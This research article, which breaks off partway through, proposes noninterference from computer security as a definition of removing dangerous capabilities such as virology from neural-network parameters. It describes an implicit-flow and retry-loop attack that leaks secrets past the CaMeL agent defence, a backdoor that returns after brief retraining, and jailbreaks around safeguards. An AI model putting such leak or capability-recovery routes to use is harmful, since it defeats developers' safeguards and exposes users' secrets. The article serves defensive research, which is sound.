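# Noninterference as a definition of capability containment in neural networks

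## Background: why developers want capabilities in removable parameters

Capability containment is the practice of confining a dangerous ability to a chosen part of a neural network, so that deleting the part deletes the ability. A capability is the ability to perform a particular type of task, such as answering virology questions or writing code, and researchers measure it by a score or an error figure on that task. Since 2024, several groups have published training methods that aim at containment. Their test results look good, but they have no agreed definition of success. Computer security researchers have spent decades studying where secret information ends up, and their work may provide one.

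### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Our World in Data puts the number of parameters at 40 for Theseus, an early maze-solving machine, and at 175 billion for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, enough to fill about 700 gigabytes of disc. A computer sets the parameters by starting from random values and correcting them little by little, using examples.

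Each correction begins with a forward pass. For a language model, the computer turns a stretch of text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through the network's layers, and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations. The computer then calculates the loss, a single number that measures how bad the prediction was. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 if p is 1, about 0.69 if p is 0.5, and about 4.6 if p is 0.01.

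The computer then works out the gradient: for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little and the others stayed put. Moving every parameter a short way against its gradient should lower the loss, and that move is one training step:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old; x)

Here θ is the list of all parameters, x is the batch of examples, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and η (the learning rate) is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. If a parameter is 0.50, its gradient is 2 and η is 0.01, the step changes the parameter to 0.50 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. In practice, developers use refinements of this rule, such as the optimizer AdamW, that also depend on a running average of earlier gradients. An example can therefore continue to affect parameter updates for a while after its own step.

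Training does not assign each kind of knowledge to particular parameters. Training on a page of virology changes nearly every parameter slightly, and training on a page of cookery changes nearly all the same ones. After billions of pages, nobody can identify where the knowledge of virology is stored. This doesn't matter for most purposes, but it is a problem for a developer who wants to remove that knowledge.

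### One capability, two kinds of user

Researchers call a capability dual-use if it can help people do both good and harm. For example, knowledge of virology can help a researcher make a vaccine or an attacker design a deadly pathogen. This example comes from *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a plain-language account by the AI company Anthropic of research that the firm AE Studio did in collaboration with it. Cybersecurity knowledge is also dual-use, because people need to understand a vulnerability whether they want to fix it or exploit it. Developers therefore risk misuse if they release a model with these capabilities, but withholding the model also prevents beneficial uses such as vaccine development.

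*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Anthropic's safeguards against such requests sometimes block honest users too. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Virology and toxicology remained blocked, so the change did little for the vaccine researcher.

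Companies currently vet users before giving them access to models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable has biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations with a beneficial purpose can apply for Mythos. OpenAI similarly offers its life-science model GPT-Rosalind to vetted developers and US government partners, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. Vetting determines who gets the version with fewer safeguards but doesn't change the weights, so an attacker who gets past Fable's safeguards effectively has access to Mythos.

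### What a developer can do about it

Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. Developers usually supplement it with classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Both leave the dangerous knowledge in the model, so a user who finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards) can access it. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou et al., 2026), a paper on capability control, distinguishes suppressing a capability in this way from removing it.

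Data filtering acts earlier, on the training text. The developer sorts the text into forget data, which teach the capability, and retain data, which are everything else, and then trains only on the retain data. The resulting filtered model is the standard of comparison for the other methods because it was never trained on the forget data. Developers of biological models already filter their training data. Evo 2's training data exclude the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and ESM3-open's exclude a large set of viral proteins, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

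The hard part of filtering training data is separating hazardous text from harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Using it meant discarding more than 8% of the training data. A looser filter would keep more harmless text but also let more hazardous text through.

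Unlearning instead starts with a finished model and trains it further, with the intention of erasing the capability. This takes little compute, but the capability often returns after a little more training. The meaning of the term is also disputed. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) would reserve "machine unlearning" for procedures whose result is at least approximately indistinguishable from a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. Training a model merely to stop answering would not meet that standard.

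Developers could also train separate models, one with virology for the vetted laboratory and another without it for everyone else. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach a gold standard but prohibitively expensive. If each of four dual-use subjects can be included or left out, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible models, and filtering the training data requires a separate training run for each. The most expensive single runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*.

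Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final training runs. The experiments behind a model don't need repeating for every version, so each extra version costs less than the first. But sixteen versions of everything in that $500 million would have cost about $8 billion, more than the entire $5 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in one quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A company with that budget could presumably afford a second version of a model, but it is less clear that it could afford sixteen. Each version also needs hardware to run on, including the one that only a handful of laboratories use.

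Removable parameters are an attempt to get all sixteen models out of a single run.

### The claim, and the evidence for it

Localization methods split the network's parameters in two. The designated parameters, θ_F, are meant to hold the capability, and the retained parameters, θ_R, are the rest of the network. In gradient routing, the approach behind most of the recent work, the type of each training example decides which parameters it may update. When training is over, the developer can perform an ablation, which means setting θ_F to zero or switching off the module that contains it. Trusted users get the model (θ_F, θ_R) and everyone else gets (0, θ_R). In Anthropic's words, "the module can simply be deleted, and the capability goes with it." (Anthropic has not used the method in any production model.)

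More precisely, containment requires that the full model has the capability and that the model without θ_F has no more of it than the filtered model, which lacks it. A small experiment shows why the comparison with the filtered model is necessary. Roland and colleagues trained a model of 26 million parameters on two million synthetic children's stories, with a removable module for each of four of the 48 story topics. They measured performance by a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.78 means that an ordinary model, trained on all the stories, reached the same loss 78% of the way through its training. They then trained each model for 75 more steps on a few stories from the missing topics, to see how much performance returned.

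| Method | Compute ratio on the missing topics | The same, after brief retraining on them |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Removable modules | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Unlearning (a method called MaxEnt) | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The filtered models were never trained on stories about the missing topics and still reached 0.78, presumably because most of a story about aliens is ordinary English. A developer therefore shouldn't aim for a score of zero, which would require a model worse than one never trained on the data. The removable modules score almost the same as the filtered models in both columns, while the unlearned model recovers nearly all of its lost score.

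Children's stories are an easy test, and "stories about aliens" can only loosely be called a capability. But the researchers got a similar result with 800-million-parameter models and real papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and the modules' results stayed close to those of data filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

### Why a low score does not settle it

If a model fails the test after a developer ablates θ_F, deleting any comparable set of parameters might have done the same damage. Researchers can check this by deleting such a set. *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent* (2026) reports that removing a selected region of parameters stopped code generation, while removing an equal number of parameters of matching size elsewhere did not. The models without the region still worked as language models. This is good evidence that the region was necessary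 for writing code, but much weaker evidence that the rest of the network contains no knowledge of code, because the region could be needed to use knowledge stored elsewhere.

*Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no score computed from a model's outputs alone can show whether its hidden layers still carry the features that were meant to be removed. For example, deleting an image classifier's output unit for "cat" drops its accuracy on cats to zero but leaves every hidden layer unchanged. More generally, for any model that passes an output-based test, one can build a second model that has identical outputs, and so the same score, but whose hidden layer also carries all the original model's features, connected to the output by weights of zero.

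They also show it happening in a trained network with a backdoor. Poisoned training images had taught the network to misclassify any picture containing a certain trigger. When only a tenth of the poisoned images were known, editing one layer cut the attack's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%. Retraining without the known images left it at 76% to 100%, since most of the poisoned images were still in the data. Judged by the network's outputs, the edit worked far better than retraining, but one to ten training steps brought the backdoor back.

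A score can also be too low. Yoon and colleagues point out that a retrained model may still give partly correct answers about material it never saw, whereas a blanket refusal drives the score toward zero. A score below the filtered model's therefore suggests that something other than forgetting has happened.

Retraining on the forget data is a more reliable test, and localization does well on it. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model of Wikipedia text and counted the training steps an attacker would need to restore it to the level of an unfiltered model. After a standard unlearning method, the attacker needed 50 steps. Their localized model took 350, the same as a model trained on data with biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science all filtered out. This is probably the best evidence that the designated parameters hold most of what the network learned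 from the forget data. However, the result comes from one attack with one recipe. Fast recovery shows that the capability was still there, but slow recovery doesn't show that it was gone, because a better attack may exist.

### Following the information

Ordinary software has a version of this problem. Access control decides who may open a file, but it doesn't stop an authorized clerk from copying a figure from the salary file into a memo that the whole office reads. Information-flow control tracks the contents after the file is open, through every copy and every calculation that depends on them. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) describes a typical policy of this kind, under which an attacker who observes a system's output cannot infer its secret input, and notes that access control and encryption do not directly enforce it. The strict form of such a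 policy is noninterference, under which changing the secret changes nothing that an outsider can observe.

Removable parameters raise problems of both access control and information flow. Giving the virology module only to a vetted laboratory is access control, which is how Roland and colleagues present their method. Whether the model without the module is safe to give to everyone else is a question of information flow, because forget data may have influenced the retained parameters θ_R during training, by a route the developer did not intend or did not think important. Ablating the module does not change θ_R, so any such influence remains.

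Work on information flow and work on unlearning each supply parts of a criterion for when deleting θ_F has removed a capability, but nobody appears to have published a complete one. Can noninterference, with the allowances that security researchers make for permitted disclosures and small leaks, provide an exact criterion? What evidence about a real network could establish that the criterion is met?

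## Noninterference in computer security

Security researchers call information high if an observer must not learn it and low if the observer may see it. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defined noninterference for a computer shared by high users, who have clearance for secrets, and low users, who do not.

### Deleting the high user's actions

Their model of a computer is a state machine. When user u gives command c in state s, the computer moves to a new state, do(s, u, c). What user u sees in state s is out(s, u). A run w is a sequence of users' commands, starting from a fixed initial state. To purge a run of a group G, one deletes every command that a member of G gave, which leaves a shorter run P_G(w). The group G does not interfere with user u if, for every run w,

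out(state after w, u) = out(state after P_G(w), u)

In other words, the low user sees exactly what they would have seen if the high users had never touched the machine.

Suppose two users share a disk of 10 blocks. The low user saves a file of 2 blocks, the high user saves a file of 3 blocks, and the low user then asks how many blocks are free. The answer is 5. In the purged run, the high user's file is missing and the answer is 8, so the high user interferes with the low user even though the low user never opened the high user's file. Giving each user a fixed quota of 5 blocks removes this interference, because the answer is then 3 in both runs.

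The equation must hold for every possible run, so a single mismatch proves interference, but no number of matching runs can rule it out. Proofs of noninterference usually use a technique called unwinding, which shows that each individual command meets certain conditions.

Training a filtered model is the machine-learning counterpart of purging, with the forget data in place of the high user's commands.

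The definition protects only what high users put into the system. McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* gives the example of a program that turns an ordinary number into a secret cryptographic key. A channel that sent every key to low users would not violate noninterference, because no high user entered anything. A neural network that worked out something dangerous from harmless training data could likewise reveal it without violating the definition. McLean solves the problem by treating the key-generating program itself as a high input.

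### Two runs of a program

For a program, it is more convenient to compare starting values than sequences of commands. Let P(s) be the state in which program P ends if it starts in state s, and let s =_L t mean that s and t have the same low values. Then P is noninterfering if, for all states s and t,

s =_L t implies P(s) =_L P(t)

Two one-line programs fail this test in different ways:

| Program | High at start | Low at start | Low at end |
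|---|---|---|---|
| low := high | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| low := high | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| if high > 0 then low := 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| if high > 0 then low := 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The first program has an explicit flow because it copies the secret into the low variable. The second has an implicit flow because the secret is never copied but determines whether the assignment happens, so the final value of low reveals whether high was positive. When high is −2, the program assigns nothing, but an observer who knows the program can still infer from the 0 that high was not positive.

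A program can also use a secret without leaking it. An exercise in *Non-interference and Non-deducibility*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, uses a function that returns y + y if x is positive and 2 × y otherwise. x determines which line runs, but the result is the same either way, so x does not interfere with it.

Implicit flows are easy to miss when a system monitors only a single run of a program. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes one that CaMeL misses. CaMeL is a system that defends AI agents against malicious instructions by labeling data as a program runs. In the example, two variables, tmp and rich, start as true. If a secret bank balance exceeds a threshold, the program sets tmp to false. Then, if tmp is still true, it sets rich to false. Finally, if rich is true, it emails the attacker.

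When the balance is high, CaMeL marks tmp as secret, because the balance decided its value. The program then skips the assignment to rich, so CaMeL never marks rich, and the email goes out. The trick dates back to work by Fenton in the 1970s. A monitor can't label an assignment that never runs, and Sabelfeld and Myers point out that confidentiality is a property of all the possible runs together. (Properties of this kind are now called hyperproperties.)

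### Integrity

The definition above was used for confidentiality, which requires that secret information not reach the wrong place. The same definition covers integrity, which requires that information from the wrong source not reach a place that people rely on, if high stands for "untrusted" and low for "trusted". Two starting states that differ only in their untrusted part must then end with the same trusted part. An agent that copies an account number from a stranger's email into a payment order fails this test, and the failure is again low := high.

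Confidentiality and integrity aren't perfectly symmetric. Sabelfeld and Myers note that a system can damage integrity without any outside influence, simply by computing something incorrectly, and noninterference doesn't rule that out.

The integrity and confidentiality readings both apply to removable parameters. Integrity concerns what the forget data may influence during training, and confidentiality concerns what somebody can extract from the retained parameters afterwards.

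### Access control and nondeducibility

The best-known access-control model for classified files is Bell and La Padula's, from the 1970s. It lets users read only files at or below their own level and write only to files at or above it. Noninterference permits some actions that these rules forbid, and forbids others that they permit. As an example of the first kind, McLean considers an unclassified user who orders the computer to copy a secret file over a top-secret one, without seeing either. On the usual interpretation, Bell and La Padula's rules forbid the command because it reads a secret file on behalf of somebody without clearance. Noninterference permits it because nothing the user sees depends on the files' contents.

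The shared disk is the opposite case, where the system obeys its file permissions but violates noninterference. No low user reads a high file, but the free-space figure still reveals the high user's activity. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, proved that Bell and La Padula's rules guarantee noninterference if "read" and "write" have their proper meanings and the rules cover every place where the system stores anything. The count of free blocks is one of those places, but file permissions typically don't cover it.

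David Sutherland proposed nondeducibility in 1986 as a different way to define the absence of information flow. A system satisfies it if a low observer can never rule out any possible high input. Encryption with a one-bit key shows how it differs from noninterference. One high user supplies a message bit m, another supplies a key bit k, and the low user sees z, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. If z is 1, then either m = 1 and k = 0, or m = 0 and k = 1. The low user can't rule out either message, and the same is true if z is 0, so the system satisfies nondeducibility. It does not satisfy noninterference, because changing m from 0 to 1 with k fixed at 0 changes z from 0 to 1.

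Noninterference seems too strict in this case, since encryption with a good key is a sensible way to send a secret. But nondeducibility is too lax. Purdue University's *Noninterference and Nondeducibility*, an earlier set of slides, points out that the system still passes if the key bit is 0 with a probability of 99%. It passes because the low user can't rule out any value of m, even though they can guess that m equals z and be right 99% of the time.

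McLean also objects that nondeducibility works in both directions. If seeing the low values never rules out a high value, then seeing the high values never rules out a low value. The definition therefore forbids a high-level auditor from keeping a record of what low users do, although information should be allowed to flow upward.

### When the system is random

If a system makes random choices, its low output can differ between two runs with identical inputs, so the definition cannot require equal outputs. Probabilistic noninterference instead requires the probability of each possible low observation to be the same whatever the high input is.

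This settles the encryption example if the system itself draws the key at random. With a fair key, z is 1 with probability 0.5 whether the message is 0 or 1, and the system passes. With the 99% key, z is 1 with probability 0.01 if the message is 0 and 0.99 if it is 1, and the system fails. A definition based only on which outputs are possible can't distinguish the two cases. McLean mentions a system that prints either an earlier secret or a random string of characters. It satisfies one such extension of noninterference, because any string might have been the random one, but it is "clearly not secure".

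Neural networks also need the probabilistic form. Training starts from random parameters, so two runs on the same data normally produce different networks. A difference between two networks is therefore not by itself evidence that the forget data caused it.

Correlation isn't enough to show interference either. McLean describes a system that, as a precaution against crashes, writes each low user's entry to a high-level audit file before writing it to a low-level file. The low-level file then always matches what the audit file contained a moment earlier. Both files record the same low user's entries, so the audit file hasn't influenced the low-level one. McLean concludes that a breach requires a causal dependency as well as a statistical one. Comparing runs helps here because it involves deliberately changing the high input while holding the low input fixed.

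### What the observer can measure

Goguen and Meseguer assume that users learn things from the system only through the function out. A proof of noninterference therefore covers only the information that out includes. Sabelfeld and Myers list several covert channels, which carry information although they weren't designed to. Secrets can leak through how long a program takes, whether it finishes, how much memory is left or how much power the computer draws. Power matters for smart cards, for instance, because they draw electricity from a terminal that may belong to the attacker.

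A program that counts down from high to zero and then sets low to 1 passes the test on end states, because the final value of low is always 1. But anyone who times the program can estimate high. Most proofs use a termination-insensitive definition, which for non-random programs compares only pairs of runs that both finish. Under this definition, a program that loops forever if high is positive and otherwise sets low to 1 also passes, though an observer who waits long enough without seeing it finish can be fairly sure that high was positive.

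Researchers usually tolerate this because each run leaks so little, often a single bit, but the leaks add up over repeated runs. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL ran inside an ordinary retry loop that nobody was tracking. Whether the security policy blocked an attempt depended on the secret, and the loop let an attacker try again with a new question. At one bit per attempt, extracting a 128-bit key would take 128 attempts.

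Their paper also defines termination-insensitive noninterference for random programs. Each high input gives a list of probabilities for the low outputs, which add up to less than 1 if the program sometimes runs forever. Two such lists are compatible if a third list, also adding up to no more than 1, is at least as large as both in every entry. This means the two lists could have become equal if the program had finished more often.

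This condition limits the leak. Half the sum of the differences between the two lists can't exceed the average of the program's probabilities of running forever on the two secrets. If those probabilities are 2% and 4%, the limit is 3%.

The guarantee is weak for programs that often fail to finish. Suppose a program runs forever half the time. The other half, it prints A if the secret is 0 and B if the secret is 1. The two lists are compatible, because a list with 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B covers both, yet anyone who sees an A knows the secret is 0. If the program always finishes, compatibility requires the two distributions to be equal, so the problem disappears.

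The definition of an observation matters just as much for a trained model, because someone who has downloaded the weights can observe far more than someone who can only read the model's answers.

### Passing through a trusted intermediary

Plain noninterference is all or nothing, and many real systems need something in between. Rushby's standard example is a device that encrypts messages before they enter a network. Messages arrive as plaintext on the red side and leave from the black side. The body of each message goes through an encryption unit, but the address goes through a bypass because the network has to read it. The designer wants information to pass from red to black only through these two components.

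Requiring that red not interfere with black is too strict, because black would then have to behave as if no message had ever arrived, but without the requirement red could send anything directly to black.

Rushby's solution, which builds on a definition by Haigh and Young, changes which actions the purge deletes. Suppose A may affect B and B may affect C, but A may not affect C directly. When checking what C sees, the purge deletes an action by A only if B doesn't act afterwards. If B does act later, A's action stays in the run, because B may have legitimately passed the information on. With longer chains, an action stays if some sequence of later actions could have carried its effect to C by permitted steps. This is called intransitive noninterference because permission for A to affect B and for B to affect C doesn't imply permission for A to affect C directly.

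Rushby illustrates the idea with four parties, U, V, W and X, and three registers, u, v and x, which all start at 0. U's action sets u to 1, V's sets v to 2, and W's sets x to u + v. X's action displays x. U and V may affect W, and W may affect X, but U and V may not affect X directly. In a faulty version of the system, X's action displays u + v instead.

| System | Order of actions | X sees | After the plain purge | After the intransitive purge |
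|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | U, V, W, X | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Correct | U, W, V, X | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Faulty | U, V, X | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The plain purge always deletes U's and V's actions, so both the correct system and the faulty one fail. The intransitive purge deletes only the actions that W had no chance to pass on, so only the faulty system fails.

Van der Meyden (2012), in *Architectural Refinement and Notions of Intransitive Noninterference*, argues that the revised definition is still too permissive. For example, two secret sources might each have a censor that sees only that source. If both sources act and then both censors act, the intransitive purge deletes nothing, whichever source acted first. The definition therefore allows the low user to see the order in which the sources acted, although neither censor could have known it.

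Van der Meyden's alternative lets each party pass on only information it was itself permitted to have. A system can meet even this condition when its censor forwards an email attachment without opening it.

None of these definitions restricts what the trusted party chooses to release. Rushby notes that specifying what the encryption unit and the bypass must do is a separate problem. It belongs to the study of declassification, which covers deliberate exceptions to noninterference.

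### A private machine for each user

Ten years earlier, Rushby (1982), in *Proof of Separability*, had addressed the simpler case in which users of a shared computer may not communicate at all. The aim was to show that each user sees what they would see on a private machine. In the disk example with quotas, the low user cannot distinguish half of a shared 10-block disk from a private 5-block disk.

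The first version of the definition requires that if two inputs to the shared machine agree on one user's part, that user sees the same sequence of outputs in both cases. Rushby found this too strict for a computer that divides its time between users, because one user's work affects how long the others wait.

The second version therefore ignores waiting by collapsing repeated outputs. The sequence 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 3, 6, 6, 6 becomes 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 6, and only the shortened sequences have to match. The final version also lets one sequence stop early, since another user might crash the machine. Rushby regarded timing channels and crashes as real security flaws, but thought the kernel (the small core of the operating system that keeps users apart) could not prevent them by itself.

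To prove that a system meets the final definition, one describes a private machine for each user and checks that the shared machine behaves like it at every step. An operation for one user must have the same effect as it would on that user's private machine, and no effect that other users can perceive. Rushby acknowledged that complete isolation is too restrictive for most real systems, and suggested allowing particular messages by dropping the second condition only for the operations that send them.

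In capability containment, the filtered model corresponds to the private machine, and the test is whether anyone can tell the ablated model from it. This comparison is harder than it was for Rushby, who could write down the private machine's operations and check them one by one. A developer has to train the filtered model, and each training run would produce a slightly different one.

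## What it means for a capability to lie in certain parameters

A developer who says that virology lies in θ_F could mean any of three things:

- **Necessity:** without θ_F, the model loses the capability.
- **Sufficiency:** θ_F provides the capability when someone adds it to a model that has general skills, such as reading English, but no virology.
- **Exclusivity:** nothing outside θ_F provides the capability, so nobody could get more virology out of θ_R than out of the filtered model.

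Researchers often call a capability "localized" after testing only one of necessity, sufficiency and exclusivity. Containment requires exclusivity because the public gets θ_R. If exclusivity holds and the full model has the capability, then θ_F is also necessary, but θ_F can be necessary without being exclusive. Containment doesn't require sufficiency, because trusted users get θ_F together with the θ_R it was trained with, so it doesn't matter whether θ_F would work in another model.

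An ablation test measures whether a capability depends on the removed parameters. It can disprove exclusivity, because a model that still answers virology questions as well as before must have some virology knowledge in its other parameters. But a failure after ablation doesn't prove exclusivity, as with the region whose removal stopped code generation.

### Three networks with the same outputs

A hypothetical network answers four questions, each with four possible answers. For each question, it scores every answer and converts the scores to probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Wrong answers always score 0. If the right answer scores 6, its probability is e⁶/(e⁶ + 3), or about 0.993.

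There are several ways to build this network. In a single-store version, θ_F holds a lookup table that adds 6 to the right answer's score, and θ_R holds nothing relevant. In a duplicate-store version, θ_F and θ_R each hold a copy of the table, and each copy adds 3. In a switch version, θ_R holds the only table, which adds 6, and θ_F holds only a number g, which equals 1. The network multiplies the table's output by g.

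| Network | Right answer's probability, intact | The same, without θ_F | θ_F necessary? | θ_F sufficient? | θ_F exclusive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single store | 0.993 | 0.25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duplicate store | 0.993 | 0.87 | No | Yes | No |
| Switch | 0.993 | 0.25 | Yes | No | No |

A filtered network, which never learned the table, would give every answer a probability of 0.25.

Ablating θ_F exposes the duplicate store, because the network still gets every question right. But a researcher who doesn't know where to look and removes one component at a time would conclude that neither copy matters, since removing either one alone leaves accuracy at 100%. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) calls this arrangement an OR gate and notes that searching by removal misses it. The opposite search, which starts from a disabled network and restores one component at a time, finds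 OR gates but misses components that only work in combination, so the paper uses both searches.

The switch is worse for the developer because it passes every behavioural test. Once g is 0, all the scores are 0 for every question, as in the filtered network. But θ_R still contains the whole table, and anyone who has the weights can set g back to 1. Retraining also reveals the table. One training step on one question, with a learning rate of 0.1, raises g from 0 to 0.45, and the network then gives the right answer to all four questions with a probability of 0.83. In the single-store network, the same step would affect only the question it used.

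*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) identified hundreds of "concept vectors", sets of weights that each encode one concept, in two open-source language models. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly suppressed them when the model ran. Deleting the vectors directly did remove the associated knowledge.

### Why the function doesn't determine the location

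The three invented networks compute the same function when intact, so a developer could not tell which one they have by studying that function. Ordinary networks also allow simpler rearrangements that leave the function unchanged.

A hidden unit is an element in one of a network's middle layers. It multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights, adds them up with a bias, applies an activation function and passes the result on through its outgoing weights. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their weights and biases, doesn't change the network's outputs. But if unit 1 was used for virology and unit 2 for cookery before the swap, deleting unit 1 afterwards removes cookery instead of virology.

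Many networks use the activation function ReLU, which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. These networks also allow rescaling. Suppose a unit contributes 3 × ReLU(2x + 1) to the output. Multiplying the incoming weight and the bias by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 gives 0.3 × ReLU(20x + 10), which equals the original for every x. At x = 1, for example, both are 9. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the general rule, which works for any positive factor and for each hidden unit independently. Permutation works with any activation function, but rescaling fails for some common ones, such as sigmoid and tanh, according to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026).

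A small weight therefore isn't evidence of a small role. Comparing θ_R with the filtered model weight by weight can also mislead, because two networks can differ in almost every weight and still compute the same function.

Some changes to the weights alter the function a network computes but not its outputs on the data a researcher has. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes this for a network's first layer. In the simplest case, an input is 0 in every test example, so its weight can take any value without changing the test results. Knowledge that only matters for unusual inputs could remain in such weights unnoticed.

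A capability might not correspond to any set of weights. For example, a capability that depends only on the sum of two weights doesn't lie in either of them. *SCALPEL* (Fu, Duan and Cai, 2026) treats a capability as a pattern of changes spread across many layers, and restricts the change to each weight matrix to rank 2. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, such a change takes only 4,000 numbers to specify, but it can alter all one million weights. A capability could therefore be simple in this sense without being confined to a module that a developer could delete.

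"Virology lies in θ_F" is thus a claim about one particular set of weights and the training that produced them. Localization methods at least make the claim definite, because the developer chooses θ_F before training starts. Without that choice, researchers must rely on an attribution method, which estimates how much each parameter contributed to an answer. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking one such method against another is circular, because both could be wrong even if they agree.

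### What counts as having the capability

The answer also depends on whether "virology" means knowledge, such as which receptor a virus binds to, or a skill, such as working out why an experiment failed. A filtered model might have few of the facts but most of the skill, having learned it from other sciences. A multiple-choice test of facts would then show a large difference between the full and filtered models, while a test of troubleshooting might show little.

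Chen and colleagues found that knowledge and skills involve different parts of a language model. Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP layers process each token by itself. One of their skill tasks was to continue a repeated pattern, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The mechanism they located for this task included 75% of the model's attention components and 6% of its MLP components. For zsRE, a set of factual questions, the figures were 37% and 56%. A developer who puts θ_F entirely in MLP layers might therefore contain facts better than skills, though Chen and colleagues did not test containment.

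A developer also has to decide how to score the capability. A pass mark can test whether the remaining capability is dangerous, but not whether the capability is contained. Suppose the full model scores 90% on a virology test, the filtered model 40% and the ablated model 55%, and the developer considers anything below 60% safe. The ablated model passes, but it has kept 15 of the 50 points that the forget data added. It therefore has more of the capability than the filtered model and doesn't meet the definition of containment.

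Continuous measures such as loss can also detect changes that accuracy misses. Removing one copy from the duplicate store leaves accuracy at 100% but raises the loss from 0.007 to 0.14.

Fu and colleagues define a capability as the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They remove it by training the model to give both the same probability. This target is clear, but a model could reach it by suppressing its knowledge at the last step, much like the switch.

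### Searching for a location after ordinary training

If capabilities settled into compact regions by themselves, developers could train normally, find the region and delete it. The evidence for this is mixed.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, tested three published methods for finding where a model stores a single fact. They used GPT-4o to reword each of 1,000 facts four times, then located every version in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Rewording a fact shouldn't change where it is stored, but the locations found for different wordings overlapped by only 37.3% with the method that identifies individual neurons (hidden units), 32.7% with the one that identifies layers, and 7.2% with the one that identifies chains of connected components.

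Setting the located neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer for 72.4% of facts, but setting an equal number of random neurons to zero lowered it for 82.6%. The paper concludes that individual knowledge can't be localized, although the experiments only show that these three methods fail to localize it.

The researchers had more success looking for neurons that matter across a whole dataset. They averaged each neuron's estimated contribution over many examples of one type and kept the outliers. When they did this separately for two halves of a set of maths problems in Llama 2 7B, the selected neurons overlapped by 96.42%. These were only 0.14% of the neurons in the MLP layers.

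They then set the located neurons to zero in the larger Llama 2 13B, using a looser cutoff that selects more neurons:

| Task | Accuracy before | Located neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying emotions | 31.96% | 0.33% | 30.96% |
| Code | 45.95% | 21.95% | 45.72% |
| Maths problems | 0.38% | 0.00% | 1.00% |

The maths row is uninformative because the model could hardly do the problems to begin with. The other two rows are good evidence of necessity, but the neurons weren't specific to their tasks. In the 7B model, removing the neurons located using code lowered the score by 8 points on code and 16 points on emotions.

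The location was also not unique. After ten epochs (passes through the training data) on the emotion task, a 7B model reached 44.9% when only the located neurons could change, and 50.0% when those neurons were set to zero and all the others could change. The other neurons could therefore acquire the capability, even if they did not hold it at the start.

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) suggest why deletion after ordinary training tends to cause damage. They trained a 344-million-parameter model on 20,000 short children's stories, plus 100 more repeated 128 times so that the model would memorize them. In a second version, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. Removing the neurons associated with the ordinary repeated stories hurt performance on new stories more than removing those associated with the random strings.

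They also prove, for a two-layer linear network and under several assumptions, that training won't store a natural memorized example separately from general knowledge. Training of this kind ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, and adjusting many existing features a little adds less to that sum than building a new one. For example, a single change of 3 adds 9 to the sum, while three changes of 1 add 3. Virology presumably resembles the ordinary stories more than the random strings, since it shares a lot with the rest of biology.

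### Locations that move

Even a correct location may not last. Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B further on various tasks and repeatedly searched for each task's circuit, the smallest set of components and connections that reproduces the model's behaviour on it. They did this 20 times per epoch for ten epochs. To measure movement, they added up the changes in every connection's effect on the output. These are the results for Mistral-7B, in units of 10⁻⁵:

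| Task | Type | Movement in attention | Movement in MLPs |
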